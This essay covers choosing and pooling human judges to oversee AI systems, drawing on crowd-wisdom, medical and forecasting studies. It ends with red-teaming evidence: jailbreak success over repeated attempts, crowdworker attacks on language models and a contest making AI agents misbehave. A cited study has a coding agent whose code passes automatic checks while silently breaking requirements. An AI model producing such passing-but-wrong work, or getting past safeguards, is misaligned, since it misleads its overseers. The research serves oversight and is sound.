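Judges who are good overall can still be this bad on particular items. Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's answers are clear, and each physician judges them correctly 80% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, perhaps because they sound sensible but rest on an outdated guideline, and each physician judges them correctly only 30% of the time. Each physician is still right 70% of the time overall, as before. But the majority of five is now right 79% of the time instead of 84%, since it gets 94% of the clear answers and only 16% of the misleading ones.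 Accuracy peaks at just under 81% with 13 physicians, then falls towards 80% as the panel grows, because the majority of a very large panel is almost always right about the clear answers and almost always wrong about the misleading ones. An expert who is right 85% of the time on both types would beat a panel of any size.

The physicians in this example never confer, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.19 because the misleading answers mislead them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that secret votes are independent. Judges who share evidence, training or working conditions tend to be right or wrong together. The entry also explains why Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence are hard to satisfy at once. Judges may well err independently within a narrow class of misleading cases, but most of them are wrong in those cases. Most judges are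 usually right across all cases, but their errors are then no longer independent. Adding judges may still help on average, but it no longer makes the majority nearly certain to be right.

A majority can therefore be accurate on average and still do badly on the answers that matter most to an overseer. If dangerous advice tends to be misleading and harmless advice tends to be clear, a larger panel could be more accurate overall but catch less of the dangerous advice.

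### Select crowds tested on forecasts

Mannes and colleagues tested these strategies on 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made of six US economic indicators. For each question, they chose the best judge, or the top two to ten, using only performance on earlier questions. The table gives each strategy's average error as a fraction of the average member's.

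| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Best judge on the previous question | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge on the full record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Select crowd, previous question | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Select crowd, full record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The single best judge did worse than the average of everyone in both the laboratory and the economic data, although the judge with the best full record beat that average in 13 of the 40 laboratory sets. Select crowds clearly beat the single judge, but their lead over the full average was smaller and not always statistically significant. With a full record, a select crowd needed seven members to beat the full average significantly in the laboratory data and six in the economic data.

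Averaging about 30 economists cut the error by only 21%, which suggests that they shared most of their errors. That figure implies a correlation of at least 0.6 between their errors, though the conversion is rough because the formula above concerns squared errors. At that correlation, averaging the whole panel would reduce error less than averaging two independent economists. Dropping the weaker economists from such a panel loses very little, which may explain why select crowds did well here.

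*The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), the final version of the research by the same three writers, covers 90 archival data sets and adds simulations. Select crowds of five performed well across a wide range of conditions. In *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, Olsson and Loveday (2015) report that the best sizes in that study were between about 5 and 13, and that Mannes and colleagues recommend taking the top five as a rule of thumb. Five is a sensible compromise because it captures much of the benefit of averaging, and the organiser only has to identify good judges, not the very best one.

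*Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, gives Soll's classroom example of how quickly the benefit of adding guesses shrinks. Students guess the value of the nickels that would fill a water bottle, and a single guess is off by $45 on average. Averaging two guesses reduces the error to $35, and adding a third reduces it to $30. Going from one person to two helps as much as going from ten to fifty.

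Olsson and Loveday ran their own test on forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the United States and the euro area, comparing methods in 30 combinations of region, variable, period and forecast horizon. Small crowds chosen by accuracy over the previous four quarters beat the full panel in 87% of the combinations, and their mean squared error was 16% lower on average. Crowds chosen on all available history did no better than the full panel on average. The forecasts spanned the financial crisis, so older results may have been a poor guide to who would do well next. Olsson and Loveday's method also usually chose only two or three forecasters, fewer than Mannes and colleagues recommend.

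### Majority votes against the best doctor

These tests all concern numerical estimates, but much of AI oversight needs a yes-or-no verdict. The closest evidence comes from medical images. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) used two sets of lower-back images. Thirteen chiropractors and radiologists had each read 300 X-rays, 50 of which showed a serious abnormality. Another fourteen had each read one of three sets of 100 MRI scans.

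The researchers formed every possible group of three readers who had seen the same images. They used a random 70% of the images to identify each group's best reader, then compared that reader with the group's majority on the remaining 30%. They repeated this cross-validation 500 times for each group. Because they chose the best reader using separate images, a lucky score on the test images could not affect the choice.

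Accuracy here means Youden's index, J, which is the share of abnormal images a reader correctly flags plus the share of normal images the reader correctly passes, minus 1. A perfect reader scores 1 and one who guesses scores 0. The majority verdict beat the best reader when the three readers' J values differed by less than 0.17 on average, and lost to the best reader when they differed by more. Readers with scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 differ by 0.13 on average, so the organiser should pool their verdicts. Scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 differ by 0.27 on average, so the organiser should follow the reader who scored 0.80.

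The arithmetic for independent readers gives a similar threshold. If two readers are right 70% of the time on both normal and abnormal images, their J is 0.40. A third reader beats the majority of the three only when right more than 84.5% of the time, which corresponds to a J of 0.69. At that accuracy, the average difference in J is 0.19. The threshold shifts with the readers' accuracy and the correlation of their errors, and the observed figure comes from groups that had many readers in common. For the MRI scans, the reference answer was also only the opinion of senior specialists.

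A larger study that Kurvers led in 2016 found the same pattern in more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*. Groups beat their best member only when the doctors were similarly accurate. This held for different group sizes, whether the best member was strong or weak, and whether the group voted or adopted the diagnosis of its most confident doctor.

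In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) drew random groups from 101 radiologists who had read 182 mammograms, and found that majority voting beat even the best radiologist in the group. This need not contradict the previous point, because their figures are averages over 2,500 random groups of each size. Pooling was better for a typical group, but the averages could easily include some groups in which one radiologist was far ahead and should have decided alone.

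Wolf and colleagues also measured the gain from a modest panel. A single radiologist recalled 76% of the patients with cancer and 34% of those without it. By adjusting the number of votes needed for a recall, groups of five could recall 86% of the patients with cancer with about the same false-alarm rate. Most of the benefit of adding radiologists came from the first nine.

### Comparisons that favour one side

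Many studies compare a panel with its average member, which makes the panel look better than it would against a good expert. For numerical scores and squared error, the panel can't lose this comparison:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their scores around the average

The last term is never negative, so the panel's average is at least as accurate as the average member, even if every member is badly biased. In the earlier example of three physicians scoring chatbot answers, the physicians' mean squared errors average 6, and physician A's is 4. Averaging one score from each physician reduces the error to about 1.1. The panel is more accurate in both comparisons, but comparing it with the average physician exaggerates its advantage over physician A, whom an organiser would actually choose.

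Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, report that individual physicians diagnosed 62.5% of online cases correctly, while groups of nine diagnosed 85.6% correctly. Groups of non-specialists also outperformed individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. But both comparisons were with typical individuals, so they don't show whether nine physicians would outperform a hospital's best diagnostician.

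The opposite mistake is to name the best member after seeing the results. Suppose ten physicians are each right 80% of the time and each judge 30 cases. By luck alone, the top scorer will get about 90% right on average. A panel whose majority is right 87% of the time would then look less accurate than that physician, although it would be more accurate than any of the ten on new cases.

Naming the winner separately for each question makes this worse. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* reports that the crowd's answer ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers on a typical question, so about a third of the participants did better, though not the same people each time. Over whole subject areas, the crowd ranked at about the 85th percentile, because even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

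A fair comparison therefore compares the panel with a judge the organiser could have chosen beforehand. Davis-Stober and colleagues find that combining judgments almost always beats picking one person, unless the organiser can identify the best judge with certainty. Past success often gives far less certainty than that. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

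## Finding the best performers in advance

The most direct way to find a strong judge is to give each candidate items with verified answers and count the correct verdicts. The reliability of the result depends on the number of items and the number of candidates. An economist who tops one survey and ranks 34th in the next was probably lucky the first time. An organiser who tests some physicians on a few dozen chatbot answers and appoints the top scorer may also choose someone who was lucky.

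### How long a test needs to be

Suppose physician A's true accuracy is 80% and physician B's is 85%, and each judges 50 answers. The standard error of a score, its typical distance from the physician's true accuracy, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of answers. That is 5.7 percentage points for A and 5.0 for B. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(5.7² + 5.0²), or 7.6 points, which is larger than the 5-point gap in true accuracy. B will therefore score higher only about 75% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

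| Items judged by each physician | Standard error of the difference | Chance that B ranks above A |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6 points | 75% |
| 100 | 5.4 points | 82% |
| 200 | 3.8 points | 91% |
| 400 | 2.7 points | 97% |

At three minutes an answer, each physician would need 20 hours to complete the 400-item test. Running a language model on it would cost little, so long tests are more practical for choosing automated graders than for choosing physicians.

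Giving both physicians the same items helps a little, because a hard item then tends to lower both scores. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, B's chance of ranking first after 50 items rises from 75% to 78%. When candidates have judged different items, the organiser must adjust for difficulty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of methods for finding skilled forecasters, describes two ways to do this. The simpler one compares each person's score on an item with the average score on that item. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates each person's skill together with each item's difficulty and how sharply the item separates strong candidates from weak ones.

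The hospital could test physicians on 25 dangerous chatbot answers and 25 safe ones, counting misses and false alarms separately. A random sample of 50 answers would be a poor test because, at the rates Draelos and colleagues found, it would include only about three to six dangerous ones. The scores would then mostly reflect how well physicians approve harmless advice. Even with 25 dangerous answers, the standard error for a physician who catches 80% of them would be 8 percentage points.

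### The winner's curse and how to correct for it

When many physicians are compared, the top scorer also looks outstanding by luck, even if all of them are equally good. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. If 20 physicians each have an 80% chance of getting each item right, the top score will average about 90% on a 50-item test and about 84% on a 400-item test. The same inflation affects top scores on any leaderboard, including those of red-teaming competitions.

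The remedy is to shrink each score towards the group average, using a formula that the psychologist Truman Kelley published in the 1920s:

estimated accuracy = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates rather than luck. If physicians are right about 80% of the time, luck on a test of 50 yes-or-no items produces a variance of 80 × 20/50, or 32. Suppose the 20 scores average 80% and have a variance of 48 (a standard deviation of about 7 points). Real differences then account for 48 − 32 = 16, so the reliability is 16/48, or one third. A physician who scored 92% has an estimated accuracy of 80 + 12/3, or 84%. On a 400-item test, luck would produce a variance of only 4 and the reliability would be 16/20, so a score of 92% would imply an accuracy of about 90%.

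With only 20 candidates, the reliability estimate is uncertain. The observed variance of 48 could easily be 15 too high or too low by chance, so a test this short can hardly show that the physicians differ at all.

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when everyone has taken the same test, but it can when some people have answered more items than others. In this group, a physician who scored 90% on 50 items has an estimated accuracy of 83%, while one who scored 88% on 400 items has an estimated accuracy of 86% and is the better choice.

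The same figures show how much an organiser can gain by testing. The most accurate of these 20 physicians would be right about 87.5% of the time on average. The top scorer on a 50-item test would average about 84.3%, and the top scorer on a 400-item test about 86.7%. The five top scorers on the 50-item test would average 82.8%. Appointing those five instead of the top scorer alone therefore lowers the average member's accuracy by only 1.5 points. Pooling their verdicts should more than make up for this unless they make mostly the same mistakes.

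### Track records in large contests

A contest with many participants and several seasons can show whether past winners keep winning. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014) used a fantasy football game in which managers choose teams of real English players and earn points based on how those players perform. Each week a manager names one player as captain, whose points count double. The researchers ranked 61,635 managers with a simple formula, fitted to earlier seasons, that used only how long and how well each manager had played. They then calculated how many points various ways of choosing a captain would have earned in the 2012/13 season.

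| Captain chosen each week | Points over the season |
|---|---|
| Choice of a random manager | 212 |
| Choice of a random manager from the top 100 | 277 |
| Most popular choice among all 61,635 | about 280 |
| Choice of a random manager from the top 10 | 302 |
| Most popular choice among the top 10,000, or any smaller top group | over 300 |

Past results explained less than a quarter of the variation in managers' later scores, but that was enough to find groups that beat the whole crowd. Among the top 10,000 managers, 93% scored under 300 points with their own captains, while the group's most popular choices scored at least 300. Following one of the top ten managers worked about as well as following a large select crowd. But an organiser can seldom pick ten people from 60,000, and the results for very small groups changed considerably with each added manager.

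Goldstein and colleagues also built a model to explain why the whole crowd did worse. In the model, the best judge is right 80% of the time, and accuracy falls gradually towards 50% down the ranking. A majority vote is most accurate with the top 61 judges. Each judge added after that is still slightly better than chance but adds more noise than information, and a very large crowd does worse than the best judge alone.

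The best-known evidence that judgment skill persists comes from the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for political events, such as a fatal clash in the South China Sea. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70% of them kept this status the following year. Across all forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

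These two figures don't fit together well. If accuracy followed a bell curve, only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay in the top 2% with a correlation of 0.65. The project put its superforecasters into elite teams, where they could share information, which may partly explain the mismatch. Teams in the tournament were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row instead of falling back towards the average. This shows that selection followed by teamwork succeeded, but not how much of the success was due to selection.

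Atanasov and Himmelstein cite lower correlations from the project, 0.37 and 0.44, between forecasters' ranks in successive seasons. In prediction markets, where participants traded on outcomes and were ranked by earnings, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.18. A later comparison, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), nevertheless found markets and polls equally effective at identifying elite forecasters, and recommends small, select crowds.

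Accuracy correlated more strongly between random halves of a forecaster's questions than between one season and the next. Researchers pooled each forecaster's questions from one or more of the tournament's four seasons and split them at random. The correlation between the halves was 0.75, though each half averaged only about 21 questions. This is far more reliable than the 50-item test in the physician example. The volunteers probably differed more in skill and effort than 20 physicians would, and a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict. An organiser could use this second advantage by asking physicians how likely each answer is to be dangerous.

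A short test may replace a season of forecasting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as established superforecasters. However, only two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an organiser who kept the top quarter would have excluded the other third.

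### Cooke's method of weighting experts

An organiser can also give better experts more weight without dropping the others. In the "classical method" that Roger Cooke introduced in 1991, each expert gives a middle estimate of an uncertain quantity, such as the number of dangerous answers among the hospital's 1,000, and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The experts do the same for about ten calibration questions whose answers the organiser already knows.

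An expert's weight is the product of two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. On ten calibration questions, about one true value should fall outside an expert's ranges. If five do, the expert's weight is close to zero, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 0.2% of the time. An expert who gives very wide ranges may be well calibrated but gets little weight because the ranges convey little.

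Much of the early evidence for this method tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, which favours the method for the same reason that a top scorer's result looks too good. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and found no clear advantage over equal weights when he tested the method on held-back questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke replied in 2017 with an analysis of 33 newer studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them on the original questions and in 26 on held-back questions, where the advantage was smaller but still too consistent to be luck.

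However, that comparison scored estimates on both calibration and informativeness, and the weighted estimates won because their ranges were much narrower. On the held-out questions, they were less well calibrated than the equally weighted estimates. An overseer who needs a trustworthy upper limit on danger might reasonably prefer equal weights.

### Scoring judges without an answer key

Verified answers are expensive and sometimes unavailable. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show that an organiser can often find accurate judges by checking how often each agrees with the others. Suppose a candidate is right with probability a, a colleague is right with probability c, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

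agreement = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

If a colleague is right 80% of the time, a candidate who is right 90% of the time will agree with the colleague on 74% of cases, and a candidate who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62%. The gap between two candidates' agreement rates is the gap in their accuracy multiplied by 2c − 1, where c is the colleague's accuracy. The more accurate candidate therefore agrees more often whenever c is above 50%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the factor is negative and the less accurate candidate agrees more often. When each candidate is compared with many colleagues, only the colleagues' average accuracy has to exceed 50%.

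The researchers tested this prediction on four data sets with known answers. The last column gives the rank correlation between how often people agreed with others and how accurate they were.

| Judges | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 political events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 questions on which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

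Kurvers and colleagues found that good judges made similar decisions, while poor judges were wrong in many different ways. When they selected people on some cases and scored them on others, about 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify a better-than-average group. The physician example needed 400 items because it involved ranking two people only 5 points apart, which is much harder. Groups of three whose members often agreed also gave more accurate majority verdicts.

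Agreement can be badly misleading when one verdict is rare. In the example of two physicians who each flagged 60 of 1,000 answers, a colleague who passed every answer without reading it would agree with either physician more often than they agreed with each other, so the method would rank that colleague first. The organiser can reduce this problem by using a test set with similar numbers of safe and suspect answers, or by replacing percent agreement with kappa.

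The method also underrates a judge who is right when most others are wrong. In the earlier example of misleading answers, ordinary physicians are right on 80% of clear answers but only 30% of misleading ones, while an expert is right on 85% of both. Two ordinary physicians agree on 66% of all answers, but the expert agrees with an ordinary physician on only 64%. The expert would therefore rank last, even though the ordinary physicians are right 70% of the time overall and so meet the 50% condition. The condition isn't enough here because the physicians' errors are not independent. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible but saw no sign of one in their four data sets. However, they found that agreement identified accurate judges only on the cases where the majority was right.

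Research by Prelec and colleagues offers a partial remedy. The organiser asks each judge for a verdict and a prediction of how many others will share it, then looks for the verdict that is more popular than predicted. A physician who knows that a guideline is outdated may expect to be outnumbered, whereas those who still follow it expect everyone to agree. The method can reveal that a minority knows something the majority doesn't, but only if some of the judges have that knowledge.

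Researchers have developed similar scores for probabilities. A "proxy score" treats the crowd's average forecast as if it were the right answer and measures each person's distance from it. In an analysis of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that proxy scores on some questions correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on others. The correlation was still 0.52 when they used only each person's first forecast, which an organiser would have almost immediately. According to *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, even single forecasters chosen this way could approximate the accuracy of much larger crowds. Relying on one forecaster would save an organiser money, but someone chosen for resembling the crowd is unlikely to catch what the crowd misses.

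Scoring people against the crowd can be more reliable than scoring them against events. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that a single outcome is partly luck. If an event has a 70% chance, even the best possible forecaster will look wrong 30% of the time. Crowd scoring mostly loses this advantage in grading, where a drug interaction is either dangerous or not. The advantage still applies if the answer key is one physician's opinion, because the average of several physicians' opinions would be steadier.

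Another measure needs no colleagues at all. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, named after the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, compares how much a judge's scores differ between cases with how much they differ when the judge repeats the same case:

ratio = discrimination / inconsistency

A good judge should score different cases differently and give the same case similar scores each time. In the earlier table, three physicians each scored three chatbot answers twice. Physician A's average scores for the answers were 7, 6 and 8. Their variance is 1, which is multiplied by the two repeats to give a discrimination of 2. Each pair of repeat scores also has a variance of 2, so A's ratio of discrimination to repeat variance is 1, about what random scoring would produce. B's ratio is 7 and C's is 4.

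By this measure B is the best judge, and B was the only one to put the three answers in the right order of danger. But A had the smallest squared error, because B's and C's scores were much too low on average. The ratio doesn't penalise this kind of bias, so it is more useful for ranking answers than for identifying which ones exceed a danger threshold. A judge who consistently scores the wrong thing, such as a physician who scores every answer by its length, would also have an excellent ratio.

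### Credentials, confidence and self-rated skill

Many organisers have neither test scores nor past verdicts and must rely on a CV or an interview. The Good Judgment Project data give some idea of how much they lose by doing so. The table shows how each signal correlates with accuracy. A positive figure means that people who scored higher on the signal made better forecasts. For signals drawn from the forecasts themselves, Atanasov and Himmelstein measured the signal and accuracy on separate questions.

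| Signal | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Revising forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | about 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Forecasters rated their own expertise very consistently from one set of questions to another (0.97), so careless answers can't explain why the ratings were useless. The result for degrees is less decisive, because most of the volunteers were highly educated. Physicians are surely better than the general public at spotting dangerous advice, but a medical degree can't help an organiser choose among physicians.

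Professional standing is little better as a predictor of accuracy in the other studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review. Physicians who had worked on a clinical trial were no better than outside observers at predicting its results. The h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a scientist's papers, had no correlation with forecasting accuracy in one study and a correlation of only 0.15 in another. Among political experts, those who advised governments and spoke to the media more often were more overconfident. Seniority is also a limited guide to accuracy. All 40 dermatologists in the skin-cancer data had at least five years' experience with the technique, but their accuracy still differed substantially.

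Confidence is more useful, but mainly for choosing between answers. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people decide individually which of two displays contained an odd item. He paired them only for the analysis and, for each question, took the answer of the more confident partner. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the more accurate partner.

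In two further experiments, people compared the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, and Koriat deliberately included pairs that most people got wrong. When most people were right about a pair, the more confident answer was again correct more often than the better partner's, by 85.9% to 82.5%. But it was correct only 19.9% of the time on pairs that most people got wrong, compared with 26.6% for the better partner. People were more confident in the popular answer, whether or not it was correct. For example, people who think Sydney is Australia's capital tend to be surer than those who correctly choose Canberra. An overseer who defers to the most confident physician will therefore tend to repeat the majority's mistakes on misleading answers.

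Because Koriat adjusted the ratings so that habitually confident people had no advantage, his results don't show whether confident people are better judges in general. Shirasuna, Honda and colleagues (2023) looked at this more directly in *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance in test questions?*, where about 300 people answered questions on cities and countries. Confidence on one question predicted accuracy on that question but often not on another. Groups of highly confident people generally did well, but their accuracy sometimes fell sharply on new questions, especially when the researchers had selected them by their confidence on a single question.

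Self-rated skill can be informative when it concerns a specific ability that the task requires. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. Each person completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. In one billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants had to notice the defects without warning, which made this a small search task.

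Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The rank correlation between Python level and success was 0.34, which is statistically significant, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success. On this evidence, an organiser hiring someone to oversee a coding agent should ask about programming experience before experience with AI tools.

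Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. When people rated their thoroughness higher than usual, they had typically spent longer on the task and were more likely to have caught the defect, but those who gave higher ratings than their colleagues hadn't necessarily checked more. An organiser could use these ratings to decide which of a person's verdicts to recheck, but not to decide whom to hire.

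The study also shows that two items would make a poor test. The share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a participant's result depended heavily on which tasks they received. The success rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed. A candidate who has seen such feedback could easily outscore a more skilled one who hasn't.

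### New tasks and new models

An organiser has to use people's results on old items to predict how well they will do on new ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise an earlier study by Philip Tetlock that compared political experts' forecasts inside and outside their specialties. Experts' calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. For the ability to separate events that happened from those that didn't, the correlation was 0.31. An expert who is well above colleagues in one field should therefore be only somewhat above them in another. Noise in both measurements lowers these correlations, so the correlation in underlying skill may be higher.

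*Improving face identification with specialist teams* tests selection in a setting closer to everyday oversight. Selecting people by their scores on screening tests modestly improved group accuracy on a real-world identification task, and combining several people's decisions improved it further.

A new AI model can change the overseer's task even when the instructions stay the same. If a chatbot stops giving obviously wrong doses and starts giving plausible advice from an outdated guideline, physicians who excelled at catching the old errors may be little better than their peers at catching the new ones. None of these studies tested the same overseers on successive models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

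The physician example suggests when a new test is more useful than a long record. The correlation between physicians' scores and their true accuracy on the same type of item is the square root of the test's reliability. That correlation is 0.58 for 50 items and 0.89 for 400. If the 400 items came from an old model, the 0.89 must be multiplied by the correlation between physicians' true accuracy on the old model and on the new one. When that second correlation is below about 0.65, 50 answers from the new model will identify the best physicians more reliably than 400 from the old one.

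## Red teaming: how attackers differ and how raters of attacks disagree

When several people search the hospital's chatbot for flaws, the hospital can combine their findings and count each flaw in full, even if only one person found it. A weak searcher therefore can't lower the result as a weak grader can. Differences between people, which are noise in grading, can be useful here.

### How much a group of searchers finds

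Suppose k people search separately, and each finds a given flaw with probability p. If their searches are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of flaws that the group finds on average is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An expert with p = 0.6 covers 60% of the flaws. Three ordinary testers with p = 0.3 each cover slightly more, 1 − 0.7³ or 66%, if their searches are independent. If all three find the same flaws, they cover only 30%, and the hospital should hire the expert. If it can afford all four people and their searches are independent, they will cover 86%.

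Testers find more of the same flaws than the formula assumes when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each of the three testers has a 55% chance of finding an easy flaw and a 5% chance of finding a hard one. Each tester still finds 30% of the flaws on average, but together they find 91% of the easy ones and 14% of the hard ones. Their overall total is 53%, which is less than the expert's 60%.

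Testers with different strengths find fewer of the same flaws. Suppose half the chatbot's flaws are medical and half are technical. Two all-rounders who each find 30% of both kinds together cover 51% of the flaws. A physician who finds 60% of the medical flaws and none of the technical ones, paired with a programmer who finds 60% of the technical flaws and none of the medical ones, covers 60%. Two such physicians cover only 42%. Each of these people finds 30% of all the flaws on average, so the hospital couldn't tell from their individual totals which pair would find the most.

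The formula also applies to repeated attempts by one attacker. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a jailbreak (an attack that gets a model past its safeguards) that has a 1% chance of working per attempt. The chance that it works at least once is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. Likewise, a grader that wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts will almost certainly report at least one false success in 400 failures. An organiser who pools findings by union should therefore have somebody reproduce each one.

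Cybersecurity is a good field for testing how often different people find the same flaws. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals to spend at least ten hours each looking for flaws in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 distinct flaws that the researchers confirmed, but nobody found more than 13. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

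The ten professionals reported 69 valid findings in total, covering 49 distinct flaws, so only 20 findings were repeats. The two common flaws account for at least half of those repeats, so at least 37 flaws were each found by only one professional. Without one of the ten, chosen at random, the university would have missed about four of the known flaws on average. An eleventh professional would probably have found some new ones.

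### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between two searches also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose tester A finds 20 flaws and tester B finds 15, with 10 in common. B found half of A's flaws. If B was equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, B's 15 are half of all the flaws there are:

estimated total = A's finds × B's finds / finds in common = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

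The hospital knows of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about 5 should remain.

This estimate is too low when the testers share blind spots. A flaw that neither would think to look for doesn't change any of the three numbers. Even a shared tendency to find the easy flaws distorts the result badly. Suppose the chatbot has 20 obvious flaws, each of which a tester has a 70% chance of finding, and 40 subtle ones, each with a 10% chance. Each tester will find about 18 flaws, with about 10 in common. The formula then gives 6 remaining flaws, when the true number is 34.

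Testers with different specialities cause the opposite error, an overestimate. The physician and the programmer would find none of the same flaws, so the estimate would be infinite. The formula is therefore most useful as a rough minimum when the testers have similar backgrounds.

Red teamers often share blind spots. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 US crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's language models say harmful things. Among their 38,961 attacks, the researchers saw none that targeted the models' ability to write code, even though part of the training data was code. Informal tests inside the company also found successful types of attack that were missing from the data set. Another 300 similar crowdworkers might not have filled these gaps.

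*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics of conversations from three red-teaming efforts with those of real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Two groups of topics, one on advice and recommendations and the other on images and software, made up 44% of the flagged conversations but no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming sample. This is partly because users also flag answers that are merely unhelpful, whereas red teamers are usually told to look for particular harms. Still, these red teams hardly tested advice, which is mostly what a hospital's patients want.

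One remedy is to tell red teamers where to search. Weidinger and colleagues gave each one a specific rule to make the model break, a type of use and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. The resulting conversations were less clustered than those from the other two efforts, which had used more open instructions. But the people who write such instructions have blind spots too. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or use red-teaming data sets. They concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the specific users involved.

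### How much attackers differ

In the data that Ganguli and colleagues collected, about 15% of the participants made about 80% of the attacks. These figures measure how active the participants were, not how skilled. The crowdworkers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some raised their earnings by submitting many near-identical attempts. The researchers estimated effectiveness separately, from how harmful the models' worst responses to each person were, and found that some people were much better attackers than others.

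Competitions give a clearer view of the best attackers. In spring 2025, thousands of people entered a month-long contest that Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Entrants tried to make AI agents built on 22 models commit 44 specified kinds of misbehaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports 1.8 million attempts and over 60,000 successes. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful, was about 3.4%. The top ten participants made at least a seventh of the successful attacks.

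The five leaders tied at 924 successes each, and the organisers ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 × 44, all five may have broken every combination of model and misbehaviour that counted, although Gray Swan doesn't say so. With so many successes, luck can explain little of their lead over ordinary entrants. But if 924 was the maximum, the contest can't show which of the five is best at finding difficult flaws. The five together would also have broken no more combinations than any one of them, so an organiser would need only one leader to cover them all, whereas the university needed all ten of its professionals.

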